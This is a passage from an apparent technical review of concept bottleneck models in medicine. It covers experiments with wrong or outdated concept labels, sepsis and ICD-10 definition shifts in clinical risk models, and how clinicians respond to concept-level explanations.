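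Medical models without a concept layer can also have outdated knowledge. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested language models on clinical scenarios in which guidance had changed or differed between countries. Without a guideline, the models often used superseded advice or American thresholds. Given the right regional guideline, they followed it in 82.4% of American scenarios and 77.0% of international ones. Given an outdated or mismatched guideline, every model did worse than with none.

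### Whether named concepts make the problem easier to fix

Supporters of CBMs can reply that named concepts at least let developers look up what a revision affects. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) calls it onerous and risky to update a trained model when clinical criteria change, since developers have to find and remove the training data that reflect the outdated concepts and add new examples. With a CBM, a developer can compare the list of concepts with the official list of changes and identify the affected outputs in an afternoon. Developers may then be able to edit only those outputs instead of retraining the whole model.

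A developer can inspect much less in an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues used simple linear formulas to predict the knee findings from such a network's internal values, the typical error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the CBMs. A developer who knew that the definition of a bone spur had changed would still find it hard to tell how the network represented bone spurs, or whether it used them at all.

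When a committee adds, removes or renames a term, the mismatch is visible in the model's list of concepts. A change in definition is harder to detect if the name stays the same. BI-RADS, for example, kept the terms "mass" and "oval" but changed which findings they cover, so a search for outdated names would miss both. Developers therefore need to record which edition the labellers used.

Leakage also makes local repairs less reliable. If the scores for other findings carry information about the outdated one, replacing only the outdated output leaves that information in place. The label head has also learned to use the old scores, including any leaked information, and may predict poorly from a new output that is more accurate but distributed differently. Developers would have to retest the whole model and refit the head if necessary.

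A named reason can also make an outdated conclusion more convincing. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how language models giving cancer advice may confidently cite evidence that was valid under earlier standards, which makes the outdated recommendation harder to detect. A CBM's explanation is shorter, but it could have the same effect. "Irregular margin: present" does not show which edition's definition the model applied, and a clinician may agree with the finding without realising that the risk attached to it has changed.

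## Experiments with wrong concept labels

The worked examples above are calculations, but researchers have also measured the effects of wrong concept labels. They corrupted the labels on purpose, trained a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on them and tested it against the original labels. The two main studies, both from 2025, used photographs of birds, animals and celebrities. Neither included a medical dataset, and both mostly introduced errors at random.

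### Random flips on birds and animals

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets. CUB, the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues also used, covers 200 species and 112 concepts, such as wing colour and bill shape. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts. The researchers flipped each concept label in the training data, from present to absent or the reverse, with a fixed probability. They also replaced some of the species labels, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as doing both. The table shows the results for independent training.

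| Labels flipped | CUB: concepts correct | CUB: species correct | CUB: species correct after a user corrects every concept | AwA2: concepts correct | AwA2: animals correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

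On the bird photographs, species accuracy fell much more than concept accuracy, because the label head relies on many concepts at once. At 96.5% concept accuracy, the model gets about 4 of the 112 concepts wrong in each photograph, and at 85.4% it gets about 16 wrong.

When every concept is corrected, the concept predictor no longer affects the result, so the fall from 99.8% to 53.1% reflects damage to the label head, which had learned from corrupted labels. With 40% of labels flipped, a user who corrected all 112 concepts would still get worse results than the clean model gives with no corrections.

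A few corrections could still help a moderately damaged model more than a clean one, since it had more errors to fix. Ten randomly chosen corrections raised species accuracy by 2.5 percentage points with clean labels, 11.8 points with 20% of labels flipped and 2.3 points with 40% flipped. Wrong corrections also harmed the damaged models more than the clean one.

The results were different with joint training. When 40% of the concept labels in AwA2, a dataset of animal images, were flipped, the joint model's concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, but its accuracy in naming the animal fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%.

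Even the 0% row contains errors. Earlier studies gave every CUB photograph of a species the same concept labels, whatever the photograph showed. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared these labels with ones annotators made for each photograph. Where the two sets disagreed, the photograph showed a feature that the species label marked as absent in 64% to 65% of cases.

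### Damage to a minority of concepts

Park and colleagues flipped the labels of all concepts at the same rate, but about 23% of the bird concepts lost more accuracy than the average. With 20% of labels flipped, the model was right 66.5% of the time on these "susceptible" concepts and 99.0% on the others. With 40% flipped, it was right 39.6% and 98.6% of the time. Similar concepts were affected each time the researchers repeated the experiment with new random flips. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the label head were all susceptible, which helps to explain why species accuracy fell so far.

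Park and colleagues suggest that flipping labels makes rare concepts harder to learn. Suppose a finding is present in 5% of images and 10% of labels are flipped. Then 4.5% of images keep a correct "present" label and 9.5% gain a false one, so about two-thirds of the "present" labels are wrong. If 40% of labels are flipped, 93% of the "present" labels are wrong. Many medical findings are at least this rare, including most of the 48 concepts in SkinCon.

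### Two remedies

The first remedy Park and colleagues tested was a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM looks for the small change to the network's weights that would increase the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error that change would produce. This makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, which in practice also makes it less sensitive to wrong labels.

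SAM raised accuracy modestly. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.2% on birds and from 82.3% to 85.7% on AwA2. With 40% flipped, it rose from 4.0% to 5.0% on birds and from 41.9% to 46.5% on AwA2. On birds, the gain was largest when no labels were flipped (74.3% to 79.0%), so SAM seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for wrong labels specifically.

In the second remedy, the user first corrects the most uncertain concepts, those with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. With 20% of labels flipped, five such corrections raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five random corrections. A model trained with SAM reached 85.1% after ten such corrections. With 40% of labels flipped, the same combination reached only 12.4%.

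These simulated users always answered correctly. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* simulated mistaken users by flipping 10% or 20% of their answers. A standard intervention treats every answer as correct, but the study also tested a model that allows for mistakes. With 20% of answers wrong on the bird photographs, that model scored 93.7 out of 100 on a summary of accuracy across interventions, and no other model scored above 84.0.

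### A different training loss

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises. CBMs normally learn concepts with cross-entropy loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient of this loss moves the model's score towards the recorded label with a strength of 1 − p, whether the label is right or wrong.

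Their alternative, concept preference optimisation (CPO), adapts a method for training language models on preferences between two answers. For each concept in an image:

1. The training program draws an answer at random, using the model's current probabilities.
2. If the answer matches the recorded label, the program makes no adjustment.
3. If it differs, the program treats the recorded label as the better of the two and adjusts the model as cross-entropy would.

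The drawn answer differs from the label with probability 1 − p, so the average push toward the label is (1 − p)², compared with 1 − p under cross-entropy. When the model gives the label a probability of 0.5, CPO halves the average push, from 0.5 to 0.25. When the model gives the label a probability of only 0.05, CPO barely reduces the push, from 0.95 to 0.90. Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels distort the average push less under CPO than under cross-entropy, because CPO's pushes are smaller in general.

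The experiments with CPO used CUB, AwA2 and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with six concepts. When 10% to 40% of individual concept labels were flipped at random, models trained with cross-entropy lost considerable accuracy on CUB and CelebA but less on AwA2. CBMs trained with CPO lost the least accuracy in their final answers and continued to respond well to corrections, except at the highest flip rates.

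In a more structured test, the researchers changed labels within groups of related concepts, such as recording red wings as brown. The table gives the results on birds. A concept score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Chance of altering each group | Species correct, cross-entropy | Species correct, CPO | Concept score, cross-entropy | Concept score, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
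| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.652 | 0.695 |

CPO led in species accuracy by 9.8 percentage points at the 40% level, but it already led by 4.7 points before the researchers altered any labels. CPO's species accuracy also held up much better than its concept score. Between the first and last rows, species accuracy fell by only 2 points, while the concept score fell from 0.952 to 0.695.

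Penaloza and colleagues also flipped labels more often where CUB's annotators had been less sure, from 10% of the labels with the highest confidence to 40% of those with the lowest. Species accuracy was 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with cross-entropy.

### How a revision differs from random error

In all these tests, some images get wrong labels while similar images keep correct ones. A revision, by contrast, changes the label of every case that meets a certain condition, often in the same direction. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images show a finding under a new definition, and the old definition also covered 100 milder cases. The table compares the old labels with the correct new labels after 10% of them have been flipped at random.

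| | 10% random flips | Old labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in total | 100 | 100 |
| Wrongly marked "absent" | 20 | 0 |
| Wrongly marked "present" | 80 | 100 |
| Wrong labels among the 100 milder cases | 10 | 100 |

When labels are flipped at random, 90% of the milder cases still have the right label, so a model that learns the majority answer will classify them correctly. The old labels mark the concept as present in every milder case, so the model learns to do the same.

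*Imperfect Segmentation Labels* (2018) makes a similar distinction for errors in outlines on medical scans. It calls an error biased if the expert would repeat it when labelling the same image again. An outdated label is biased in this sense as long as the expert keeps using the old definition, even though the label was correct when the expert made it.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give a condition under which wrong labels do no lasting harm. Let δ be the recorded label minus the true one, and let a be the value of an image feature that the network uses. The condition is that the average of δ × a across the images is zero for every such feature. Errors unrelated to the image's content meet this condition. Old labels violate it if the reclassified cases look different from the rest, because δ is then 1 for a recognisable kind of image and 0 for the others.

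### Experiments with systematic errors

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the effect of wrong concept labels on artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes, for which they knew the true concepts. When they flipped 25% of the labels at random, the model's concepts were still 98% correct. They then used labels from two image models, CLIP and DINOv3, whose mistakes depend on what the image shows. The resulting concepts were only 56% and 58% correct, respectively. The comparison is not exact because the researchers did not match the number of wrong labels across the tests.

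This difference did not show in the final answers when each model's label head was trained on its own concept scores, as all three models were at least 99% accurate. When the researchers replaced these heads with the correct rule for turning true concepts into answers, accuracy was 98% with randomly flipped labels, but 54% with CLIP's labels and 78% with DINOv3's. A hospital could have the same problem if it updated only the label head of an outdated model.

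Park and colleagues obtained a similar result when they used ChatGPT to assign CUB's concepts to each bird species. Each mistake therefore applied to every photograph of that species. By their measure, only 21.8% of ChatGPT's annotations agreed with the human ones. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's annotations still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% with human labels and 57.7% when 10% of the labels were flipped at random. Because ChatGPT's mistakes were consistent, most species probably still had a distinctive list of concepts, even if many of the concepts no longer meant what their names suggest.

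Two experiments on medical scans support different conclusions, though neither used a concept bottleneck model (CBM). Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks to outline brain tumours on MRI. Distorting the training outlines at random, even by unrealistic amounts, reduced the networks' scores for overlap with the correct outlines by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by 5 pixels reduced the scores by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift reduced them by about 53% for three of the four networks. However, the random errors could average out because the program drew a new distortion each time it reused an image, whereas a real dataset usually has one fixed label per image.

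In *GreenRFM*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found that flipping labels at random did more harm than relabelling uncertain findings. They trained a network on findings in abdominal CT scans, which a language model had labelled as present, absent or uncertain based on radiologists' reports. Flipping 40% of labels at random cut the network's score from 0.856 to 0.529, where 0.5 is guessing. Relabelling every uncertain finding as absent cut it only to 0.828, and relabelling them all as present cut it to 0.785. Unlike the random flips, this relabelling didn't change any definite findings. A revised definition can reverse definite findings too, so the mild effect of the relabelling is little evidence that revisions do little harm.

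The same researchers documented a real difference in definition. Chinese radiologists reread 554 chest CT scans that a public dataset labels as showing hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. By local reporting practice, only 188 (33.9%) had a hernia worth reporting. The other 366 labels changed from positive to negative. No labels could change the other way because the radiologists reread only positive cases. The exercise did not measure how the label changes would affect a model.

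### What carries over to a revision

Revising definitions will probably also cause uneven damage, since a revision affects some concepts and leaves others alone. Average concept accuracy can therefore stay high while a few outputs become badly wrong. Interventions should again be of limited help, since even a correct one can make a prediction worse, as in the earlier example. Some models are also likely to give accurate final answers despite inaccurate concepts.

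The harm from random label errors does not predict the harm from a revised definition. Randomly flipping 10% of concept labels lowered the bird model's performance by 16.6 percentage points, but a revision that changes 10% of labels could leave a model's diagnoses unchanged until someone corrects a concept. Tolerance of random errors does not predict the effect of a revision either, because a model can learn systematic differences in labelling. The model trained on SkinCon, for example, reproduced its labeller's lower rate of marking redness on dark skin.

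The remedies are also unlikely to work against outdated labels:

- CPO weakens the push of each label, but if every similar image has the same outdated label, all the pushes still go in the same direction.
- Uncertainty-guided correction may miss the affected cases, because a model trained on consistent old labels can be confident about them. A user who followed the ranking would then check them last.
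- A model that allows for users' mistakes could discount a clinician who correctly applies the new definition.

These methods may be more useful for a dataset that mixes old and new labels. If 30% of the milder cases have old labels and the rest have new ones, the errors within that group resemble random noise, and a model could still learn the new definition from the majority. This would fail if the old labels came mainly from one hospital or scanner, because the model could learn to apply the old definition to images from that source.

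Another option is to delete outdated labels. Vorontsov and Kadoury found that giving some scans the wrong patient's outline did more harm than leaving those scans out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* trained CBMs with 30% to 70% of concept labels missing, by ignoring the gaps. Those gaps were random, whereas deleting labels after a revision could remove every example of the affected concept.

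### An experiment that would imitate a revision

None of these experiments trained a CBM on labels from before a medical revision and tested it on labels from after it. Such an experiment could use breast images and the two latest editions of BI-RADS:

1. Radiologists label the same images under both editions. They also repeat some of the labels under the old edition, to show how often they change their minds without any revision.
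2. Researchers train one CBM on the old labels, a second on the new labels, and a third on new labels with random flips. The flips match the number of labels that the revision changed for each concept.
3. They test all three against new labels, reporting the reclassified cases separately.
4. They replace the predicted concepts with the new labels and measure whether each diagnosis improves or gets worse.

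The third model is essential because it would separate the damage caused by the pattern of the errors from the damage caused by their number. A version of the experiment that needs no new labelling could start from a dataset that records measurements, such as the diameter of a skin lesion, and create the "old" labels by moving the cut-off. However, it would cover only revisions that change a cut-off.

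## How models score when a definition changes

Hospitals use several definitions of sepsis at once, and software can apply each one to the same stored records. Researchers can therefore run a model once and score its predictions against each definition. Much of the evidence from real changes of definition concerns sepsis, partly because nobody has to relabel the cases by hand.

### One sepsis model under three definitions

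*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Early Detection of Sepsis model from Epic, a health record software company. The model combines many decision trees, and each hospital group trains a copy on its own records. Epic reported that 78 healthcare organisations were using version 2 in May 2025.

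Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained its copy on about 250,000 emergency visits and hospital stays from early 2023. The training target was Sepsis-3, the 2016 definition of sepsis. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not influence treatment or the records that later determined who had sepsis.

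Dutta and colleagues' evaluation covered 198,494 encounters and used three definitions of sepsis. These were Sepsis-3, the Adult Sepsis Event (the public health definition described earlier), and SEP-1, which US hospitals use for official quality reporting. SEP-1 still relies on the older SIRS signs of inflammation, combined with organ dysfunction.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
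| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning before onset | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The AUROC measures discrimination, the chance that the model scores a random encounter with sepsis above a random one without it. A model that guessed would score 0.5. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged encounters that had sepsis. The AUPRC summarises that share across all possible thresholds, and a model that guessed would score about the frequency of sepsis.

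For Sepsis-3, the best-balanced threshold was a score of 9. At that score, the model flagged 82.4% of the encounters with sepsis (its sensitivity) and 19.3% of those without, so staff would have had to check 8.7 flagged encounters to find one true case. The predictive values for the other definitions probably come from different thresholds. At a score of 9 the model flagged about 42,000 encounters, and if the 6.8% predictive value for SEP-1 applied to them, they would include more SEP-1 cases than there were in total.

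The model has its highest AUROC under SEP-1 and its highest AUPRC and predictive value under Sepsis-3. But Sepsis-3 also counts the most cases, which makes any alert more likely to be right. The model's AUPRC is about 13 times what guessing would achieve under SEP-1, 8 times under Sepsis-3 and 6 times under the Adult Sepsis Event.

A model trained on Sepsis-3 was better at identifying SEP-1 cases than Sepsis-3 cases, probably partly because the definitions place onset at different times. The evaluation used each patient's highest score before onset, so a later onset gave the model more data and more chances to reach a high score. Median onset was 5.8 hours after arrival for SEP-1, 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours for the Adult Sepsis Event. The AUROCs follow the same order, with SEP-1 highest and the Adult Sepsis Event lowest.

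The overall figures also include many easy cases. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Only 6 of those 135,163 visits met the Adult Sepsis Event definition, because it requires four days of antibiotics. A model can do well under that definition partly by giving low scores to people about to go home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event, compared with 0.75 under Sepsis-3 and 0.84 under SEP-1.

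The gap was even wider among the 9,704 patients admitted after planned surgery, where the same scores could look close to guessing or very good depending on the definition. The AUROC was 0.60 for the Adult Sepsis Event, 0.84 for Sepsis-3 and 0.91 for SEP-1, although the last figure is based on only 55 cases.

All three definitions were in use at the same time, so this is not quite a test of a revision. The SEP-1 comparison also tests a model trained on the newer definition against labels from a definition that keeps the older signs, whereas after a revision hospitals have a model trained on the older definition. Butler and colleagues give the 2016 redefinition of sepsis as an example of a definition-level shift, but Dutta and colleagues did not test a model trained before the redefinition on labels from after it.

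The effect of a definition is very hard to isolate when scores come from different patients. Dutta and colleagues list earlier results for version 1 of the Epic model: an AUROC of 0.63 under a definition based on SEP-1, 0.77 under Sepsis-3 and 0.83 under diagnosis codes. Different teams obtained these figures from different patients, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the definitions caused. The meta-analysis *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* found a higher pooled AUROC, 0.93, for models that took their sepsis labels from diagnosis codes, but those models also differed in other ways.

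### Three readings of one definition

Agreeing on Sepsis-3 does not settle the matter, because it defines what sepsis is but not when it starts. A model that is supposed to give early warning needs a start time. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, compared three readings that researchers already use:

- Organ failure: sepsis starts when the SOFA score has risen by two points.
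- Suspected infection: sepsis starts when doctors take a blood culture or give the first antibiotic, whichever comes first. Both have to happen, within a set time of each other.
- Earlier of the two: sepsis starts at whichever of those events comes first.

Suppose a patient enters intensive care at midnight. The SOFA score rises by two points at 2 a.m., doctors take a blood culture at 9 a.m., and they start antibiotics at 11 a.m. Sepsis starts at 9 a.m. under the suspected-infection reading and at 2 a.m. under the other two.

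Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of algorithm on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Every hour, the algorithms predicted whether sepsis would start within the next six hours. One used boosted decision trees, one was a neural network for sequences, and one was a survival model, which estimates the time until an event. The researchers excluded patients whose sepsis started within four hours of entering intensive care, so the patient in the example would be excluded under two of the readings but included under the suspected-infection reading.

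To see how much these exclusions mattered, the researchers repeated the analysis with the strictest set, which comes from the "earlier of the two" reading. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Reading of onset | Exclusions | Boosted trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | Its own | 0.832 | 0.805 | 0.799 |
| Organ failure | Strictest | 0.832 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| Suspected infection | Its own | 0.869 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
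| Suspected infection | Strictest | 0.851 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Earlier of the two | Its own (the strictest) | 0.829 | 0.793 | 0.780 |

When each reading of the definition had its own exclusions, the best algorithm under "earlier of the two" (0.829) scored below the worst algorithm under "suspected infection" (0.844). An algorithm's score differed by up to 0.064 between readings, while algorithms under the same reading differed by at most 0.049. Someone who compared two papers without checking their definitions could easily pick the weaker algorithm.

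When the same exclusions apply to every reading, the reversal disappears. The best algorithm under "earlier of the two" still scores 0.829, but the worst under "suspected infection" falls to 0.795. Changing the reading now changes the score by at most 0.022, compared with about 0.05 for changing the algorithm. Most of the original effect therefore came from which patients remained in the study. The suspected-infection reading had kept patients like the one in the example, whose organs had been failing for hours before the official onset, and they are presumably easier to identify.

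Under that reading, also counting samples other than blood cultures as a sign of suspected infection lowered the boosted trees' score from 0.869 to 0.847. Changing the period in which the SOFA score had to rise made little difference, though it considerably changed the number of patients.

Cohen and colleagues retrained every algorithm for each reading of the definition. Their results therefore show how hard each reading is to learn, but not how well a trained model would perform if a hospital switched from one reading to another.

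Papers on sepsis models often leave out the details needed to check how a change in definition affects a model's score. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies and assessed the quality of 21. Only two of the 21 provided the data or code needed to reproduce their sepsis labels. Two of the reviewed studies applied the Sepsis-3 definition to the same database, MIMIC-III, but one found 1,840 patients with sepsis and the other found 570.

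A higher score does not show that a definition is better. Cohen and colleagues say their results are not a reason to adopt the suspected-infection reading. If a committee defined sepsis as a temperature above 38°C, a model that received the current temperature could detect it perfectly, but the definition would still be useless. Evidence about which definition is right has to come from other sources, such as reviews of medical records. Dutta and colleagues cite a review in which the Sepsis-3 criteria for infection caught more true infections than the Adult Sepsis Event criteria, but also included more patients without an infection.

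### The switch to ICD-10

The US changed its diagnosis codes in October 2015. Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, studied the effect of this change in insurance claims from people with coronary artery disease. They trained a neural network to predict heart failure or stroke, using only patients whose prediction date was before 2014, and then measured its AUROC each month. The AUROC declined gradually at first, then dropped quickly between October and December 2015.

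The model failed even though Lee and colleagues had converted the old codes with the official crosswalk and kept only the first three characters, which stand for broad categories. Some categories still became about twice as common or more after the switch. One was chronic ischaemic heart disease, which is unlikely to have doubled suddenly among people who already had coronary disease.

Lee and colleagues show the drop in a graph without stating its size, but they give results for several models trained on records from before the switch and tested on patients from 2016 onwards. The models were right for 62% to 64% of patients when predicting heart failure 90 days ahead, and for 53% to 54% when predicting it 360 days ahead. Guessing would have been right for half, because the researchers had matched each patient who developed heart failure with one who did not. The models were therefore weak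 after the switch, but how much of the weakness the switch caused cannot be determined from these results.

The timing also leaves some doubt about the cause. For a patient with a prediction date in October 2015, only the last few entries in the medical history that the model used were in the new codes. Those entries may carry extra weight, but the later diagnosis of heart failure or stroke was also recorded in the new codes. The study does not separate these effects.

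Old records were still useful. A model trained only on records from the first three months after the switch predicted heart failure 360 days ahead with an AUROC of 0.58. Adding the much larger set of older records, with more weight on those that resembled the new ones, raised the AUROC to 0.66.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, avoided one of these problems by predicting death in hospital, which does not depend on diagnosis codes. They used 239,246 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database that covers 2008 to 2019. They trained a separate model for each year on patient characteristics and codes, then tested it on every year. Models generally did best when the training and test years came from the same coding era, even though the researchers had grouped the codes into broad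 chapters to make the two systems comparable. The death rate was stable, so it cannot explain the pattern.

The evidence for a sudden break is weaker than it looks. To protect privacy, MIMIC-IV gives admission dates only within three-year groups, so the year assigned to an admission can be wrong by one. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the break look sharper, although their main conclusions held when they analysed the three-year groups instead. They also found a statistically significant match between the years when the data changed and the years when performance changed. But that test used only 12 years, and two gradual trends could also match, because each would tend to split into an early and a late group. Hospital care also changed in other ways over the same period.

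Two other studies found little effect. *Development of Phenotyping Algorithms for the Identification of Organ Transplant Recipients* reports an F-score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, of 0.92 before the switch to new codes and 0.89 after it. A transplant is a distinctive event, and its codes may have changed less in meaning than those for common diseases. The study dates the switch to October 2014, a year too early, so its "after" group probably includes a year of old codes.

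*An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* compared two models for predicting death, one using ICD-9-CM codes and the other ICD-10 codes to fill gaps in a clinical registry. They scored 0.784 and 0.788, which suggests that the newer codes are just as informative. This does not contradict the drop that Lee and colleagues saw, because their model was trained on one coding system and then applied to the other, while each of these models used only one.

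### Stable rankings and shifting probabilities

Some clinical models remain stable for years. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, studied two German hospitals, one a community hospital and the other a specialist centre for heart disease and diabetes. They trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier records and tested them on records from later years, up to 2021.

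| Condition | AUROC, community hospital, 2018–2021 | AUROC, specialist hospital, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Acute kidney injury | 0.898–0.907 | 0.908–0.915 |
| Delirium | 0.962–0.976 | 0.936–0.947 |
| Sepsis | 0.955–0.964 | 0.974–0.984 |

None of the differences between years was statistically significant. Calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match the actual rates, was less stable. It shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the specialist hospital. It did not shift for kidney injury at either hospital.

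AUROC may not reveal the effect of a changed definition because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model correctly predicts risks of 5%, 20% and 40% for three groups of patients, and a narrower definition then removes half of the cases in each group. The true rates become 2.5%, 10% and 20%. The model still ranks the groups correctly, so its AUROC barely changes, but every risk it predicts is now twice the true rate.

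Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the source of the labels explains the difference between the conditions. Their labels for sepsis and delirium came from diagnosis codes that staff assigned at discharge, and coding habits can change. The labels for kidney injury came from a published rule applied to laboratory results. The kidney dataset also had many more cases, so the researchers tested whether this had hidden a shift. When they reduced the dataset's size and the frequency of kidney injury in it, calibration remained stable. This makes the labelling explanation more plausible, but they did not test it directly.

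A model can also create more work while its AUROC stays stable. At the community hospital, the sepsis model raised an alert in 11.9% of cases in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the recorded frequency of sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts probably increased because longer patient records gave the model more information. An analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of clinical usefulness.

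The study is limited evidence that models still perform well after a definition is revised, because it did not include a revision with a known date. The researchers had also removed the specialist hospital's records from before 2017, partly because its staff had recorded much less delirium in earlier years. The increase in recorded delirium coincided with efforts to recognise the condition better. Training a model on those older records would have more closely tested what happens when a label's meaning changes.

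### No direct test of a concept model

No published study appears to have trained a medical model on expert-defined concepts under one official edition and tested it under the next. The models above predict risk directly from measurements, codes or notes, without a concept layer. They can therefore show that a final score changes with the definition, but not whether a displayed finding is out of date or whether correcting it would improve the diagnosis.

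Recent work on breast images has most of the materials needed to test how models score when a definition changes. For *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), two specialists independently labelled findings on breast ultrasound images using the BI-RADS vocabulary, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. Its experiments included 732 cases from one collection and 452 images from another. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) compares the BI-RADS categories radiologists assigned with and without help from a concept-based model. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), a radiologist scored whether a model interpreted and combined findings as BI-RADS prescribes. All three papers treat BI-RADS as a single standard, and none appears to compare editions.

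The nearest controlled experiment uses financial, demographic, cybersecurity and network data rather than medical data. In *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, Lamaakal (2026) built tests in which the definition of the target changes while the stored records stay the same. For example, if a bank lowers the amount that makes a transaction suspicious from 5,000 to 3,000, only transactions between those amounts need new labels. Lamaakal's method finds the records that a revision could affect, relabels them and adjusts the model. Across the tests, the adjusted models were 92.3% accurate after the method reprocessed 14.7% of the old records.

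Most of the revisions in these tests are rules that software can apply, unlike a new description of an irregular margin. The revisions also change the final target rather than an intermediate finding used to reach a diagnosis, so the tests do not cover a mismatch between the two stages of a concept bottleneck model.

The 2025 update of the SOFA score may be the easiest medical revision to test, because software could calculate most of the organ scores under both versions from stored measurements. Researchers could use those scores as concepts, train a model on the original version and test it on the new one.

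*Clinically credible MRI radiogenomics in adult-type diffuse gliomas* reviews models that predict the genetic features of brain tumours from scans. It notes that the labels can change as tumour classification develops, and recommends monitoring models in use for changes in the taxonomy as well as in the patients and scanners.

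## What clinicians do when shown concept-level explanations

The evaluations in the previous section scored models without anyone acting on their output. In a clinic, an outdated concept mostly affects patients through the clinician who reads it, so the harm depends on whether that person accepts, ignores or corrects it. None of the studies below showed clinicians outdated concepts, but they measured how explanations affect diagnoses and how people respond to advice that is wrong for other reasons.

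### Automation bias and its two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, for example by removing a harmless mole because a model reported a blue-white veil. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

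Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may not be typical of routine screening.

Errors of commission are easy to overcount because a clinician who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. A stricter measure counts only cases where someone answers correctly without help, then switches to a wrong answer after seeing the advice. Of the studies below, only Rosbach and colleagues report this measure.

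### Named features in melanoma diagnosis

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) tested a concept-based model with 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists or dermatology residents. The model looks for named features in a dermoscopic image and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. This makes it a concept bottleneck model (CBM) whose label head is a fixed rule.

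Each clinician diagnosed the same set of images three times, with at least two weeks between rounds. A set contained seven melanomas, seven naevi and one repeated image.

1. In the first round, clinicians worked alone. They gave a diagnosis, chose the features that supported it from a list and marked them on the image.
2. In the second, they also saw the model's diagnosis.
3. In the third, they saw the diagnosis, the names of the features behind it and an outline of where the model had found each one.

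| | Alone | With the model's diagnosis | With diagnosis and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
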